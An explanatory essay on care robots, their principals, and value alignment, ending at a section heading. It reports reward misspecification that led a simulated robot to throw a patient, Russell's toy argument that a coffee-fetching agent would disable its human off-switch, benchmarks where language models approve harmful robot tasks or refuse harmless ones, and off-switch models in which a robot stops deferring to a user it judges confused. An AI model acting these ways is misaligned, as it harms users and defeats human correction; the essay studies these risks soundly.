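# Whose needs does a care robot serve?

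## What are care robots, and whose goals could they pursue?

A care robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts to help a person who needs care because of age, illness or disability. The help may be physical, such as lifting or fetching, or it may be monitoring, coaching (reminders, exercises, prompts to eat or wash) or company. The user is the person who receives the care, even if someone else bought or controls the robot. Family and friends who look after the user are informal carers, and paid staff are professional carers.

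A care robot's objective is whatever its programmers wrote or trained its software to achieve, and the user is seldom one of those programmers. A daughter may want the robot to keep her father safe, his care home may want it to save staff time, and he may want it to bring him a beer. A robot's principal is a person or organization whose goals it is meant to pursue. Much of the argument about care robots concerns who the principal is or ought to be, and whether the robot does pursue that principal's goals.

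### Kinds of care robot

Definitions of care robots differ in borderline cases. In *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 248 publications on the care of older people. They borrow a definition of a robot as a movable machine that performs tasks automatically or with some autonomy, and add that it must have a body that can interact with its surroundings. They divide care robots into two overlapping groups: physically assistive robots, which carry, lift and fetch, and socially assistive robots, which converse with people or help people interact with one another.

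The builders of AIREC, a humanoid on a wheeled base at Waseda University in Tokyo, want it to help people physically, for example by lifting them out of bed. Stretch 4, a thin wheeled robot from the Californian firm Hello Robot, can coach a person through exercises and daily routines. ElliQ, a swivelling tabletop device, keeps people company.

*介護現場の人手不足を補う「ヒト型助手ロボット」* (ITmedia NEWS, 2026) describes eLive, a monitoring system from the Japanese sensor maker Technos Japan. A sensor on the bed detects movement, and staff see on a phone whether the resident has sat up, got out of bed or left. They can also look through a camera, so they go to the room only when they think they need to. eLive is not a robot on a strict definition, since it does not move, but it is relevant here because staff use its output to decide when to visit a resident.

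### What the machines can do in late 2026

*Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026), an Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times, describes the best-documented recent case in a private home, that of Brian and Brenda Marquis in New Hampshire. Brian has a traumatic brain injury and dementia, and his wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. A University of New Hampshire laboratory supplied them with a Stretch 4 robot, which they call Robbie, and the National Institute on Aging, a US government agency, funds the project. Several times a day Robbie rolls out of the hallway and asks Brian a yes-or-no question, such as whether he wants to exercise now. If he agrees, its screen plays an exercise video. Robbie also reminds him about meals and medicine, and prompts him to wash, but only after he has entered the bathroom. The model costs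 nearly $30,000.

Brenda Marquis, in LaPresse's *Robbie, il robot caregiver che si prende cura di una coppia* (2026), counts 27 tasks and estimates that they replace about eight and three quarter hours of work by her or a paid aide, though she doesn't say over what period. This is one couple's estimate, not a trial result. It does show that a robot can be useful while doing very little physical work, since the items the Associated Press lists from Brian's routine are all prompts and instructions. Stretch 4 does have a gripper, which can fetch a water bottle and hold it while a person drinks through a straw.

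Robots that have to handle objects do worse. D1, a wheeled humanoid from the Tokyo firm Zeals, had its first field test in care at Hospitalment Bunkyo Sendagi, a private care home in Tokyo. It understood spoken commands and delivered objects. But when it tried to pour from a glass jug, its arm shook, it spilled the liquid, and repeated attempts failed, the Hong Kong outlet HK01 reports in *日本試用ZEALS人形機械人D1！倒水手震頻繁*. Technicians at the test conceded that it was far from practical use. D1's price starts at 5 million yen (about $32,000), and each arm can lift at most 5 kg, according to Infobae's *Japón planea operar 10 millones de robots con IA en 2040* (2026).

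Lifting a person is harder still, and is among the most hazardous jobs that care staff do. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first transfer of a medical dummy from bed to wheelchair by a humanoid without human intervention. They trained AIREC's controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements in a simulator, receives a numerical score called a reward, and comes to favour the movements that score well. One part of the reward rose as the robot's arms and trunk came close to chosen points on the person's body. Another rose as the body moved along a rough path to the wheelchair, but counted only while the robot kept the body close. Training a competent controller took about an hour on a single graphics card running 2,048 simulations in parallel.

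The physical demonstration was more modest than the simulation. The dummy was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, and the team had loosely wrapped its wrists and knees together. AIREC replayed a slowed-down movement from the simulator without adjusting to the dummy, and the same replay sometimes worked and sometimes failed. The robot could not have lifted a typical adult. Miller and colleagues calculate that each shoulder motor would need about 375 newton metres of torque (turning force) to hold a 50 kg person half a metre away, but AIREC's motors are rated at 220. They regard strength as an engineering matter, since stronger motors exist. Safety worries them more, because the usual kind of neural network offers no guarantee against dangerous movements when the situation changes slightly. Older Japanese robots, including RIBA, lifted real people between 2006 and 2015, but a carer stood by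 to raise the legs and make fine adjustments.

The care robots of late 2026 are better at telling people what to do than at doing things for them. A robot that works mainly by reminding and suggesting influences the user's own decisions, so whose goals it pursues depends a good deal on who chose the suggestions.

### Why governments and care providers want them

Care robots are supposed to ease a shortage of care workers for ageing populations, a problem that is most advanced in Japan. A record 29.6% of Japanese people are aged 65 or over, according to government figures from September 2026 that the Chinese portal 凤凰网 relays in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026). Infobae cites the United Nations' medium projection of 35.3% for 2040. ITmedia NEWS reports that Japan's health ministry estimates the country will need about 2.72 million care workers in the 2040 fiscal year, some 570,000 more than it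 had in 2022. But the workforce fell by about 28,000 in 2023, to 2.126 million, the first drop since Japan's long-term care insurance began in 2000.

Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare bases its case for care robots on staffing and the quality of care. Mitsubishi Research Institute's *介護ロボット等による生産性向上の取組に関する効果測定事業 事業概要* (2022), an outline of a study the ministry commissioned, gives the shrinking working-age population as the reason to raise productivity in care homes, and maintaining and improving care quality as the purpose. The ministry's *介護ロボット導入活用事例集2021* (2022), a casebook for care providers, cites staff shortages and back pain among staff. The Tokyo start-up Enactic also aims to relieve staff, and plans to sell a humanoid called Ena in 2028. Ena would do cleaning, laundry and night-time watching, which by one estimate make up about 30% of care staff's work, so that staff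 can concentrate on bathing, toileting and moving residents.

One American household, the Marquises, faces a similar shortage. They are entitled to 112 hours of home help a week but often struggle to fill 20.

Demography only partly explains the shortage of care workers. Japanese care workers earned about 271,000 yen a month in 2024, against roughly 340,000 across all industries, and the Associated Press likewise attributes the American shortage to low wages, high turnover and heavy workloads. Robots do not solve the problem of low pay. Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green, who directs research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, warns in *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?* that people may lose access to human support if policymakers treat technology as the answer to the shortage and do not invest in human carers too.

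### Five possible principals

At least five parties have a claim to be the robot's principal. They can want quite different things from the same machine.

- The user wants the task done in a bearable way and wants a say in it. Brian Marquis, who had trouble remembering to wash, said of Robbie that "it just really kind of set me free almost". Users also want human contact, and control over the technology in their lives, as Emmer De Albuquerque Green points out.
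- The informal carer wants relief, and wants to leave the house without fear. Brenda Marquis used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave her husband alone for long. Now she goes to the shop herself, or out to play mahjong.
- The professional carer wants less lifting and fewer wasted trips down the corridor, but also wants to keep the job. Care workers in an Oxford project on AI in social care feared redundancy, worse pay, and unpaid hours spent learning new systems.
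- The owner or payer, which may be a care home, an insurer or a government, wants more care from the same staff and budget. In the 2025 fiscal year the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *令和７年度 介護現場におけるDX・タスクシェア促進事業* offered care homes three quarters of the cost, up to a limit, of robots that take over part of the staff's communication with residents. Its stated aim was to lighten the load on staff.
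- The maker wants sales, and often data as well. Zeals' chief executive, Masahiro Shimizu, said of a hospital test of D1 that it was important to collect training data as well as to make sure that the robot was really useful.

One organisation can hold two of these positions. Charm Care, a Japanese operator of homes for older people, has been trying out humanoids made by donut robotics and is buying 300 million yen of the company's shares, according to a company press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). An operator that owns shares in a robot maker has a financial reason to want the robots to succeed, separate from its residents' needs.

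The outcomes people choose to measure are a fair guide to whose goals count in practice. *Miroki at Annie Girardot Nursing Home*, by the French maker Enchanted Tools, describes a pilot in which the company's robot reminded residents to drink and checked on their wellbeing. The project's planned measures were time saved, residents reached and physical effort spared. In *Impact of a Non-Verbal AI Communication Robot on Care Staff*, Haba, Miyashita and colleagues studied whether LOVOT, a robot that offers company without speech, improved the quality of life of nurses, care assistants and physiotherapists at a Japanese facility after the 2024 Noto earthquake.

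A care robot can serve other people's goals without harming the user. A rested carer is usually a better carer, and Robbie seems to have suited both Marquises. At a facility that installed eLive, visits to residents' rooms reportedly halved and falls dropped by a fifth. That is a gain for both staff and residents, though any residents who liked the visits may have lost something. What should happen when the principals disagree is a separate problem.

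### The control problem in one home

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "control problem" to the question of how people could keep a machine far more intelligent than themselves from acting against their interests. The developers must get the machine to do what they intended. Bostrom pairs this with another problem of delegation, in which the people who pay for a machine must get its developers to build what they asked for. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell traces the control problem to the standard way of building AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. If they have left out something people care about, a more capable machine does more harm.

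Both authors have in mind machines that could outmatch humanity, whereas a neighbour can unplug a robot that spills drinks. But control depends on the gap in ability between the robot and the person it cares for, which can be wide. Someone lying in the arms of a lifting robot cannot overpower it or reach the plug, and someone with dementia may not notice that it is doing the wrong thing. A stop button is only a partial safeguard. AIREC's built-in safety stops often halted the robot while it was lowering the dummy into the wheelchair, which would have left a real person hanging in the air.

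Russell's point about objectives also holds at this scale. For comparison, Miller and colleagues trained a version of their controller whose transport reward depended only on how near the simulated person came to the wheelchair. On the longer route, two of five training runs ended with the robot launching the person through the air, and a third ended with it carrying the person upside down by the ankles. The reward favored these behaviors because they brought the person closer to the wheelchair. Whether a care robot can acquire objectives that nobody intended is a larger question, but this failure would have been the same whoever had given the order.

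Whether a robot does what it is told is therefore a separate question from who tells it what to do. The thrown dummy is an example of a robot failing to do what it was told. But even when a robot works perfectly, we still need to ask who decides what it does. Robbie follows a care protocol that hangs on the Marquises' wall and, according to the couple, follows it well. The reporter, Matt O'Brien, does not record how much of that protocol Brian chose. A more reliable robot would follow the protocol more closely, but this would not give Brian any more say over what was in it.

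### Autonomy, independence and degree of automation

Independence, autonomy and degree of automation are easy to confuse. For example, a woman with a tremor may like tea at four o'clock. Her independence is her ability to make the tea without help. Her autonomy is her authority to decide whether she has tea, when, and how strong. The degree of automation is how much of the work the robot does unaided.

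Suppose a robot boils the water, pours, and brings her the cup whenever she asks. Automation is high and the robot serves her autonomy well, because she gets what she wants, but she is no more able to make tea than before. If her son reprograms it to serve weak decaffeinated tea at three, the degree of automation stays the same, but she loses authority over her own tea. A different robot might decline to pour and talk her through each step instead. It does less of the work, and her independence may improve with practice, but if she was tired and only wanted to sit down with a cup, it has overruled her for the sake of a skill she may not care about. If a carer steers the robot from another room, automation is low, and her autonomy depends on whether the carer asks her what she wants.

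Researchers do not always use the words this way. Leineweber and colleagues borrow a definition in which "autonomy" belongs to the machine and means automation. Miller and colleagues write that relying on human carers compromises a person's autonomy because his or her independence in moving about then depends on someone else being free. A lifting robot might let that person get up at seven instead of whenever the staff arrive, which is a gain in autonomy, but the person would still need help to get up. Miller and colleagues also quote Henry Evans, who became a pioneer of assistive robotics after a stroke left him mute and quadriplegic, as calling robots "the best hope for significant independence". Evans would not be independent in the narrower sense, because he would still need help with almost everything, but he could decide when it came.

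## Does a care robot have objectives of its own?

A robot that keeps telling a woman to sit down can seem to want something she doesn't. People who speak of a robot's own objectives may mean the score its software maximises. They may also mean sub-goals that would help with almost any task, such as keeping the battery charged or staying switched on, or desires and interests like a person's.

Engineers write down the scores that robots are designed to maximise. AIREC's lifting controller had such a score, but some care robots have none. A machine that plays a reminder at noon because someone scheduled it does not maximise a score, although the person who scheduled it had a purpose.

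There is no good evidence that any care robot has desires, but people readily attribute them to machines that talk. Many newer robots converse using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review of research on chatbots that encourage exercise, reports that many participants took a chatbot's conversational cues as signs of real emotional or social capacities. The review treats these capacities as simulated because it holds that language models have no subjective experience. No one can prove that they have none, but a chatbot's warm words are weak evidence of feeling, since the program learned from human writing and its makers may have designed it to seem human. Whether a machine could have needs that matter morally is a separate question.

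### A robot that prevents falls

Designers can rarely measure directly what they want, so they use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. The number of falls an older person has is a natural proxy for their safety.

Suppose a robot loses 10 points whenever its user falls (the numbers are invented). She falls an average of 0.3 times a month if the robot encourages her to go for walks, for a score of −3, and 0.1 times if it discourages them, for a score of −1. The software therefore discourages walks, and she spends the day in her chair.

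Her muscles weaken, but the score does not include this. The weakness even increases the scoring advantage of keeping her in the chair. If her risk of falling has doubled after six months either way, to 0.6 falls a month with walks and 0.2 without, the scores are now −6 and −2, and the advantage has grown from 2 points to 4. The score would be close to zero, the best possible, if she never stood up again.

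A longer planning horizon might help. A program that counted falls over several years and correctly predicted the weakening could calculate that walks now prevent falls later. But her strength would still count only as a means of avoiding falls, and the score would improve if she became bedridden.

The obvious fix is to reward steps as well. Suppose the designers add 0.1 points for every thousand steps, and the robot can now also press her to walk even when she is tired.

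| What the robot does | Expected falls a month | Steps a month | Score for falls only | Score for falls and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourages walks | 0.1 | 10,000 | −1 | 0 |
| Encourages walks | 0.3 | 60,000 | −3 | +3 |
| Presses her to walk when tired | 0.5 | 90,000 | −5 | +4 |

Encouraging walks now scores higher than discouraging them, as the designers hoped, but pestering the woman to walk when she is tired scores highest, and she falls more often than before. The designers can lower the reward for steps. Below 0.04 points per thousand steps, the robot goes back to keeping her seated, and above about 0.067 it pesters her. It does what they intended only between those values, and they can find that range only because this example lists every option and its exact risk, information they would not have for a real home.

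The new score also reflects someone's judgement about how to weigh walking against falling. At 0.1 points per thousand steps, 100,000 steps make up for one fall. The woman may weigh them differently, or have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. She might accept a real risk to visit a friend but none to pace a corridor, yet a step counter records both walks the same way.

American hospitals have shown much the same pattern without robots. In 2008 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, stopped paying hospitals the extra cost of treating certain injuries that patients suffer during their stay, including those from falls. In 2017 three physicians, Matthew Growdon, Ron Shorr and Sharon Inouye, argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that efforts to prevent falls were keeping older patients immobile. *Falls vs. Mobility* (2017), a summary of their article by the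 patient-safety organisation ECRI, links immobility in hospital to a higher risk of functional decline, adverse events and readmission. Inouye's remedy resembles the reward for steps. She wants Medicare to develop quality measures that promote mobility, according to Hebrew SeniorLife's *Limiting Patient Mobility in Hospitals May Do More Harm than Good*.

KFF Health News' *‘Fear Of Falling’* reports that older patients who walk as few as 275 steps a day in hospital are readmitted less often within 30 days. Patients who are less ill also walk more, so walking may not account for all of the difference. The same article describes a programme in which staff or volunteers helped patients to walk, and a study of the hospitals using it found no reported falls during that help. Walking with someone may well be better than either staying in the chair or walking alone. A robot's software can select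 that option only if the designers have included it, and a robot that cannot catch a falling person would have to call a human to help.

The same caution applies to measured results. Falls reportedly decreased at the facility that installed the eLive bed monitor, but the decrease alone doesn't show whether residents became steadier or spent less time standing and walking.

### Fetching the coffee

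A robot could also acquire aims that are not part of its score. Staying switched on helps with nearly any task, so a sufficiently capable planner might protect its own power supply whatever task its designers gave it. Very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

Stuart Russell stated the argument in its simplest form in a public Facebook exchange in 2019, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He was replying to Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They had written in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate.

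Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probabilities of what happens next, and the rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. For example, if the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of a shutdown is 1%, pressing the button raises the agent's expected score from 0.99 to 1. Pressing carries no penalty, so the best plan includes it, even though the model contains no emotion, hatred or instinct for survival.

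LeCun replied that people would have to be remarkably stupid to build a powerful machine with such an objective and no safeguards. He said they could add a term to the objective. With a penalty of half a point for pressing the button, the agent would score 0.5 by pressing and 0.99 by not pressing, so it would leave the human alone. If another bad behaviour appeared, they could add another term. He added that a robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Zador objected that attacking people is risky for any robot that is not omnipotent, since they may retaliate. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not an answer anyone would expect to see.

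Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem. In the model as stated, pressing the button is optimal, and it is beside the point that nobody needs to give machines a survival instinct. On safeguards, Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective. Russell added that designers put wrong objectives into machines all the time. LeCun had said that Facebook stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He cited these as objectives that people corrected, while Russell took them as examples of wrong objectives in a system that reached billions of people.

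Russell is right about the model, and LeCun is right that the model leaves out everything designers might do to prevent the result. What divides them is whether designers can foresee enough. A penalty for pressing one button covers only that button, and a mobile robot could achieve the same end by staying out of reach. (Russell's own proposal is to leave the machine uncertain about its objective, which under some conditions gives it a reason to accept a shutdown.)

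LeCun's point about finished tasks is less reassuring for a care robot than for one that fetches coffee, because the task of keeping someone safe never ends. On Russell's reasoning, a robot given that task would always have a reason to avoid being shut down. But the argument applies only to a machine that can predict its own shutdown, plan around it and act on that plan. Nothing in the published accounts of Robbie suggests that it can do any of this. Driving to a charger is not good evidence of self-preservation either, since a robot normally does so because a programmer wrote a rule about low batteries. There seems to be no documented case of a care robot working out for itself that it should avoid being switched off. Software agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, but those incidents are not evidence about the care robots now in use.

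### When someone asks for harm

A robot can do serious harm just by carrying out a request, even if the score it optimizes is sound and it has no hidden sub-goal. The risk grows as engineers use language models for planning, because these models accept any instruction given in ordinary words.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested four chatbots available in December 2023 (*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, 2024; published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, 2025). They told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms, described what the robot's cameras showed, and asked it to fill in a table rating a list of tasks. In one version the chatbot rated only how difficult each task was, and in the other it also rated whether the task was acceptable. The list mixed 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and spying, with ordinary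 ones such as making coffee and washing dishes.

HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, rated 10 of the harmful tasks acceptable. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, accepted 8, Google's Gemini accepted 3, and Microsoft's CoPilot, running GPT-4, accepted only 1. CoPilot's one accepted task, taking mobility aids such as wheelchairs away from the people who use them, was also the only one that all four chatbots accepted. Wording made a large difference. All four rejected "sexual predation" under that name, but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

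No robot moved in this test. Azeem and colleagues ran each version once, so the counts are not reliable rates. Their standard does not require rates, because it treats a system as unsafe after one dangerous approval, much as one failed critical part grounds a new aircraft. They argue that a robot needs the owner's permission to move a wheelchair into a corner, even when the move might be innocent because the owner has just got into bed, and the prompt mentioned no permission.

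In another part of the study, a version of GPT-3.5 was asked how far a factory robot should trust various people as workmates. It gave low trust to people described as blind, mute or paralysed. The task came from an existing design in which a robot can use its trust in a person to decide how much weight to give that person's commands. A care robot built this way could give less weight to the commands of the people it was there to help.

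*Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), King's College London's announcement of the journal paper, calls popular models "currently unsafe" for general-purpose robots. The safety results were almost two years old by then. Researchers have since run similar tests on newer models, but with different tasks, so those tests don't show whether current models would still agree to take the wheelchair.

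The largest of these tests resembles care work. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 language models, the newest from April 2026, in charge of a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. The models' responses violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models whose weights anyone can download, and newer models did better in both groups. Extra training on medical text did not significantly improve the results.

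A robot can also fail its user by refusing a harmless request, such as a request for water. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote every instruction into a harmless one, and Claude Opus 4.6, which belongs to the model family with the lowest violation rate, refused about a third of the harmless versions. Some of the harmful instructions are also ambiguous. One tells the robot to turn up the oxygen on a life-support machine at once, which could be dangerous meddling if the speaker is a visitor but good practice if the speaker is a nurse.

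These models only wrote plans, but Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, connected GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to a cheap robot arm and gave it three hazardous household tasks, including putting a knife in a toy basket. The model never refused in 15 trials. It attempted the harm every time and completed it in four. The control software prompted the model only for the next movement toward the goal. When Grover asked before the first movement whether the model would carry out the instruction, its answers would have stopped all 15 hazardous trials and none of 15 harmless ones. Azeem and colleagues had seen a smaller effect of this kind. When they asked about acceptability as well as difficulty, wrong decisions fell from about a fifth of the tasks to about an eighth.

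Three tasks are too few to establish how well the extra question works, but they show that a model can recognise a hazard when asked about it and still follow the instruction if nobody asks. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that puts six leading models in control of simulated robots on eleven tasks, is also meant to measure failures that text-only tests miss. The paper warns against treating a good score as certification that a model is safe on a real robot.

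### Is the user's quarrel with the robot?

In all these tests, the harmful aim came from the person giving the instruction. This fits the common claim that a conflict between a user and a robot is usually a conflict between the user and whoever set the robot's objective.

One way to test the claim is to imagine showing that person what the robot is doing. Suppose the manager of a care home chose the fall-prevention score. If the manager sees the woman sitting in her chair all day and is content, because falls bring complaints and lawsuits, then the claim is right. She and the manager want different things, and the robot serves the manager. If the manager is dismayed, nobody wanted this outcome, and the score was a poor proxy for what the manager did want. The hospital case looks mostly like the second kind, since Medicare presumably wanted fewer injuries and had no interest in weaker patients.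 So does the case of the simulated patient whom AIREC's controller threw through the air because its reward was badly designed. The model's low trust in paralysed people is even further from anyone's intention, because it probably came from patterns in the training text.

LeCun accepts something close to the claim. In his exchange with Russell, he said the problems Russell described belong to law, economics, policy and ethics, and have nothing to do with AI as such. He thought people need a way to change objectives quickly when problems surface. Russell also considered the company that runs the machine for profit, but he thought the company made correction harder. In a care home, how soon a problem surfaces depends on what it is. A fall produces a report the same day, while six months of muscle loss may produce none.

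Nobody has counted such conflicts, so "usually" is a guess. The claim is nearly true by definition for a robot like Robbie, which follows a protocol that people wrote. It also fits the wheelchair request if "whoever set the objective" includes anyone who can speak to the robot, such as an abusive relative. It fits less well when a robot has learned its behaviour from a score or a mass of text, because nobody specified that behaviour in detail. People are still responsible, since someone chose the score or put the model in the robot. The problem would remain even if the user chose the objective herself. She might well tell the robot to stop her from falling, and a robot that took her literally would keep her in the chair.

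## Can a robot be built to want only what its user wants?

The robot that kept a woman in her chair had a fixed score, and the score left out most of what she cared about. Stuart Russell proposes that designers stop giving machines fixed scores. In *Human Compatible* he argues that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy people's preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should learn about them from what people do. The designers of such a care robot would not tell it to prevent falls. They would tell it to do what its user wants, and it would have to find out how she weighs the risk of a fall against a walk to see a friend. (Whether a robot should aim at people's preferences at all, or at what is good for them, is a separate question.)

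### The assistance game

Programs could already learn something about what people want through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and works out which reward would explain it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why this is not enough for a helper. First, someone who makes coffee every morning evidently wants coffee, but a robot that simply copied the preference would want coffee for itself. It has to aim for the person to get what she wants. Second, the technique assumes that people act as if they were alone, but someone with a helper may slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

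Their alternative, which Russell co-wrote, is a model now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, who are on the same side. The model consists of:

- a set of states, which are the possible situations, such as where the cup is and whether the kettle is hot;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, with the probability of each next state given what both of them do;
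- a reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants;
- starting probabilities for the state and for θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Only the human knows θ. At each step, both the human and the robot see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. Both receive the same reward, so the robot does well only if the human does. The robot has a belief about θ, meaning a probability for each value θ might have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play its part in a best joint strategy using only the current state and this belief, without keeping a record of what came before.

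The model includes only one human. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when there are several, each may gain by misleading the robot about what he or she wants.

### A belief update in the kitchen

Suppose the woman with a tremor goes into her kitchen at four o'clock. Based on past afternoons, the robot estimates a 60% chance that she wants tea and a 40% chance that she wants cocoa (all the numbers in this example are invented). She takes the milk out of the fridge. According to the robot's model of her, she does this 90% of the time when she wants cocoa and 30% of the time when she wants tea.

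The robot multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the milk in that case. This gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for cocoa and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for tea. It then divides each result by their sum, 0.54, to get new probabilities of two thirds for cocoa and one third for tea.

Suppose the robot gains 1 point for fetching the right tin and loses 2 for fetching the wrong one, because she has to send it back. Asking her first loses 0.2 points, because she is tired of questions, but the robot then fetches the right tin, for a total of 0.8. Fetching the cocoa at once has an expected score of ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2 = 0, so the robot asks. It would stop asking once it was about 93% sure which tin she wanted. Nobody had to write a rule telling it to ask, because asking has the higher expected score whenever the robot is unsure enough.

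The woman has a reason to make her wishes easy to read. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who makes two items by hand, in any mix of paperclips and staples, after which a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. On her own she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. If the robot initially treats every weighting as equally likely and assumes she is acting as if alone, it infers only that she prefers paperclips, probably by a good deal. It then makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

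All of this depends on the robot's model of how she behaves, which supplies the 90% and the 30%. If she often picks up the wrong carton, the milk is weaker evidence than the robot takes it to be. If the robot assumes that she picks things up at random, the milk gives it no information, and it still rates tea as more likely.

### Why the robot would accept being switched off

Russell's coffee-fetching agent had a reason to disable the human who might switch it off, because a shutdown could only lower its score. A robot that is unsure what its user wants may instead have a reason to let the user switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when it does.

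In their game, the robot is considering one action, whose value to the user is U. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot can act without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth the average value of U, written E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer to her by announcing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

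A perfectly rational user allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring to her therefore yields the larger of U and 0, with an average value of E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average can't be less than E[U] or 0. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives.

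Suppose a robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. There is a 0.9 probability that the user wants them gone, in which case throwing them out is worth +10, and a 0.1 probability that the pile contains letters she treasures, in which case it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the robot asks first, she says yes if she wants the papers gone and no if the pile contains the letters, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Her ability to say no, which acts as an off switch, is therefore worth 2 points to the robot because she can use it to save the letters.

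This works because her decision carries information about U. If the robot treated a shutdown as a random event, waiting would never be worth more than the better of its other two options, acting and switching itself off. The benefit of deferring also shrinks as the robot becomes surer of what she wants. If it were 99% sure that she wanted the papers gone, deferring would gain only 0.2 points, and if it were certain, deferring would gain nothing.

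### A user whom the robot takes to be confused

People make mistakes, so let e be the probability that the user misjudges an action, stopping a good one or allowing a bad one. The good action now contributes 9(1 − e) and the bad one −2e, so deferring is worth 9 − 11e. This is less than 7, the value of acting at once, when e exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18.

If the robot estimates that she gets one decision in four wrong, deferring is worth 6.25, so it throws out the papers without asking. Its only aim is still to give her what she wants, but it has calculated that it is a better judge of that than she is.

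The robot estimates the error rate in this calculation, and its estimate may be far from the truth. A diagnosis on file, slurred speech or slow answers could raise the estimate, even for a woman who knows exactly which letters she wants to keep. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, but that this argument would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability. That is right if the robot can tell physical disability from impaired judgement, but nothing in the game ensures that it can.

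The kind of mistake the user makes also matters. If her only mistakes are to allow bad actions, deferring is worth 9 − 2e, which never falls below 7, so the robot always has a reason to ask. If her only mistakes are to stop good ones, deferring is worth 9 − 9e, and the robot stops asking once e passes 2/9, or about 0.22. In this example, therefore, a user can agree to everything and still keep her off switch, but she loses it if the robot estimates that she refuses too often.

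Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which people seldom get important decisions wrong. The probability that the user allows the action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. This describes someone who is careless about small things. Confusion may not spare the large ones. (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxes this assumption.)

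The robot would defer to her more readily if it were less sure what she wants. If it gave only a 0.6 probability to her wanting the papers gone, acting would be worth −2 and deferring 6 − 14e, so it would keep asking her until it estimated her error rate, e, at above 3/7 (about 0.43). But designers can't just make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

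Even a user who never makes a mistake may lose her veto if the robot knows things that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants some files deleted. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and her software assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. At worst, code for the old version fails harmlessly on the new one, but code for the new version would crash the old one. If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing which version the code is for, and the pair scores 1 point on average. They score 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. Letting them communicate a little can make the assistant defer less. A care robot with bed sensors and a medication record would often be in the assistant's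 position.

These results also assume that asking has no downside. In the papers' example, a question that caused more than 2 points of annoyance would not be worth asking, even if the user never made mistakes. At three in the morning, most questions bother the user more than the answers help, which is one reason a robot might make many decisions at night without asking.

### Obeying the order or working out what she meant

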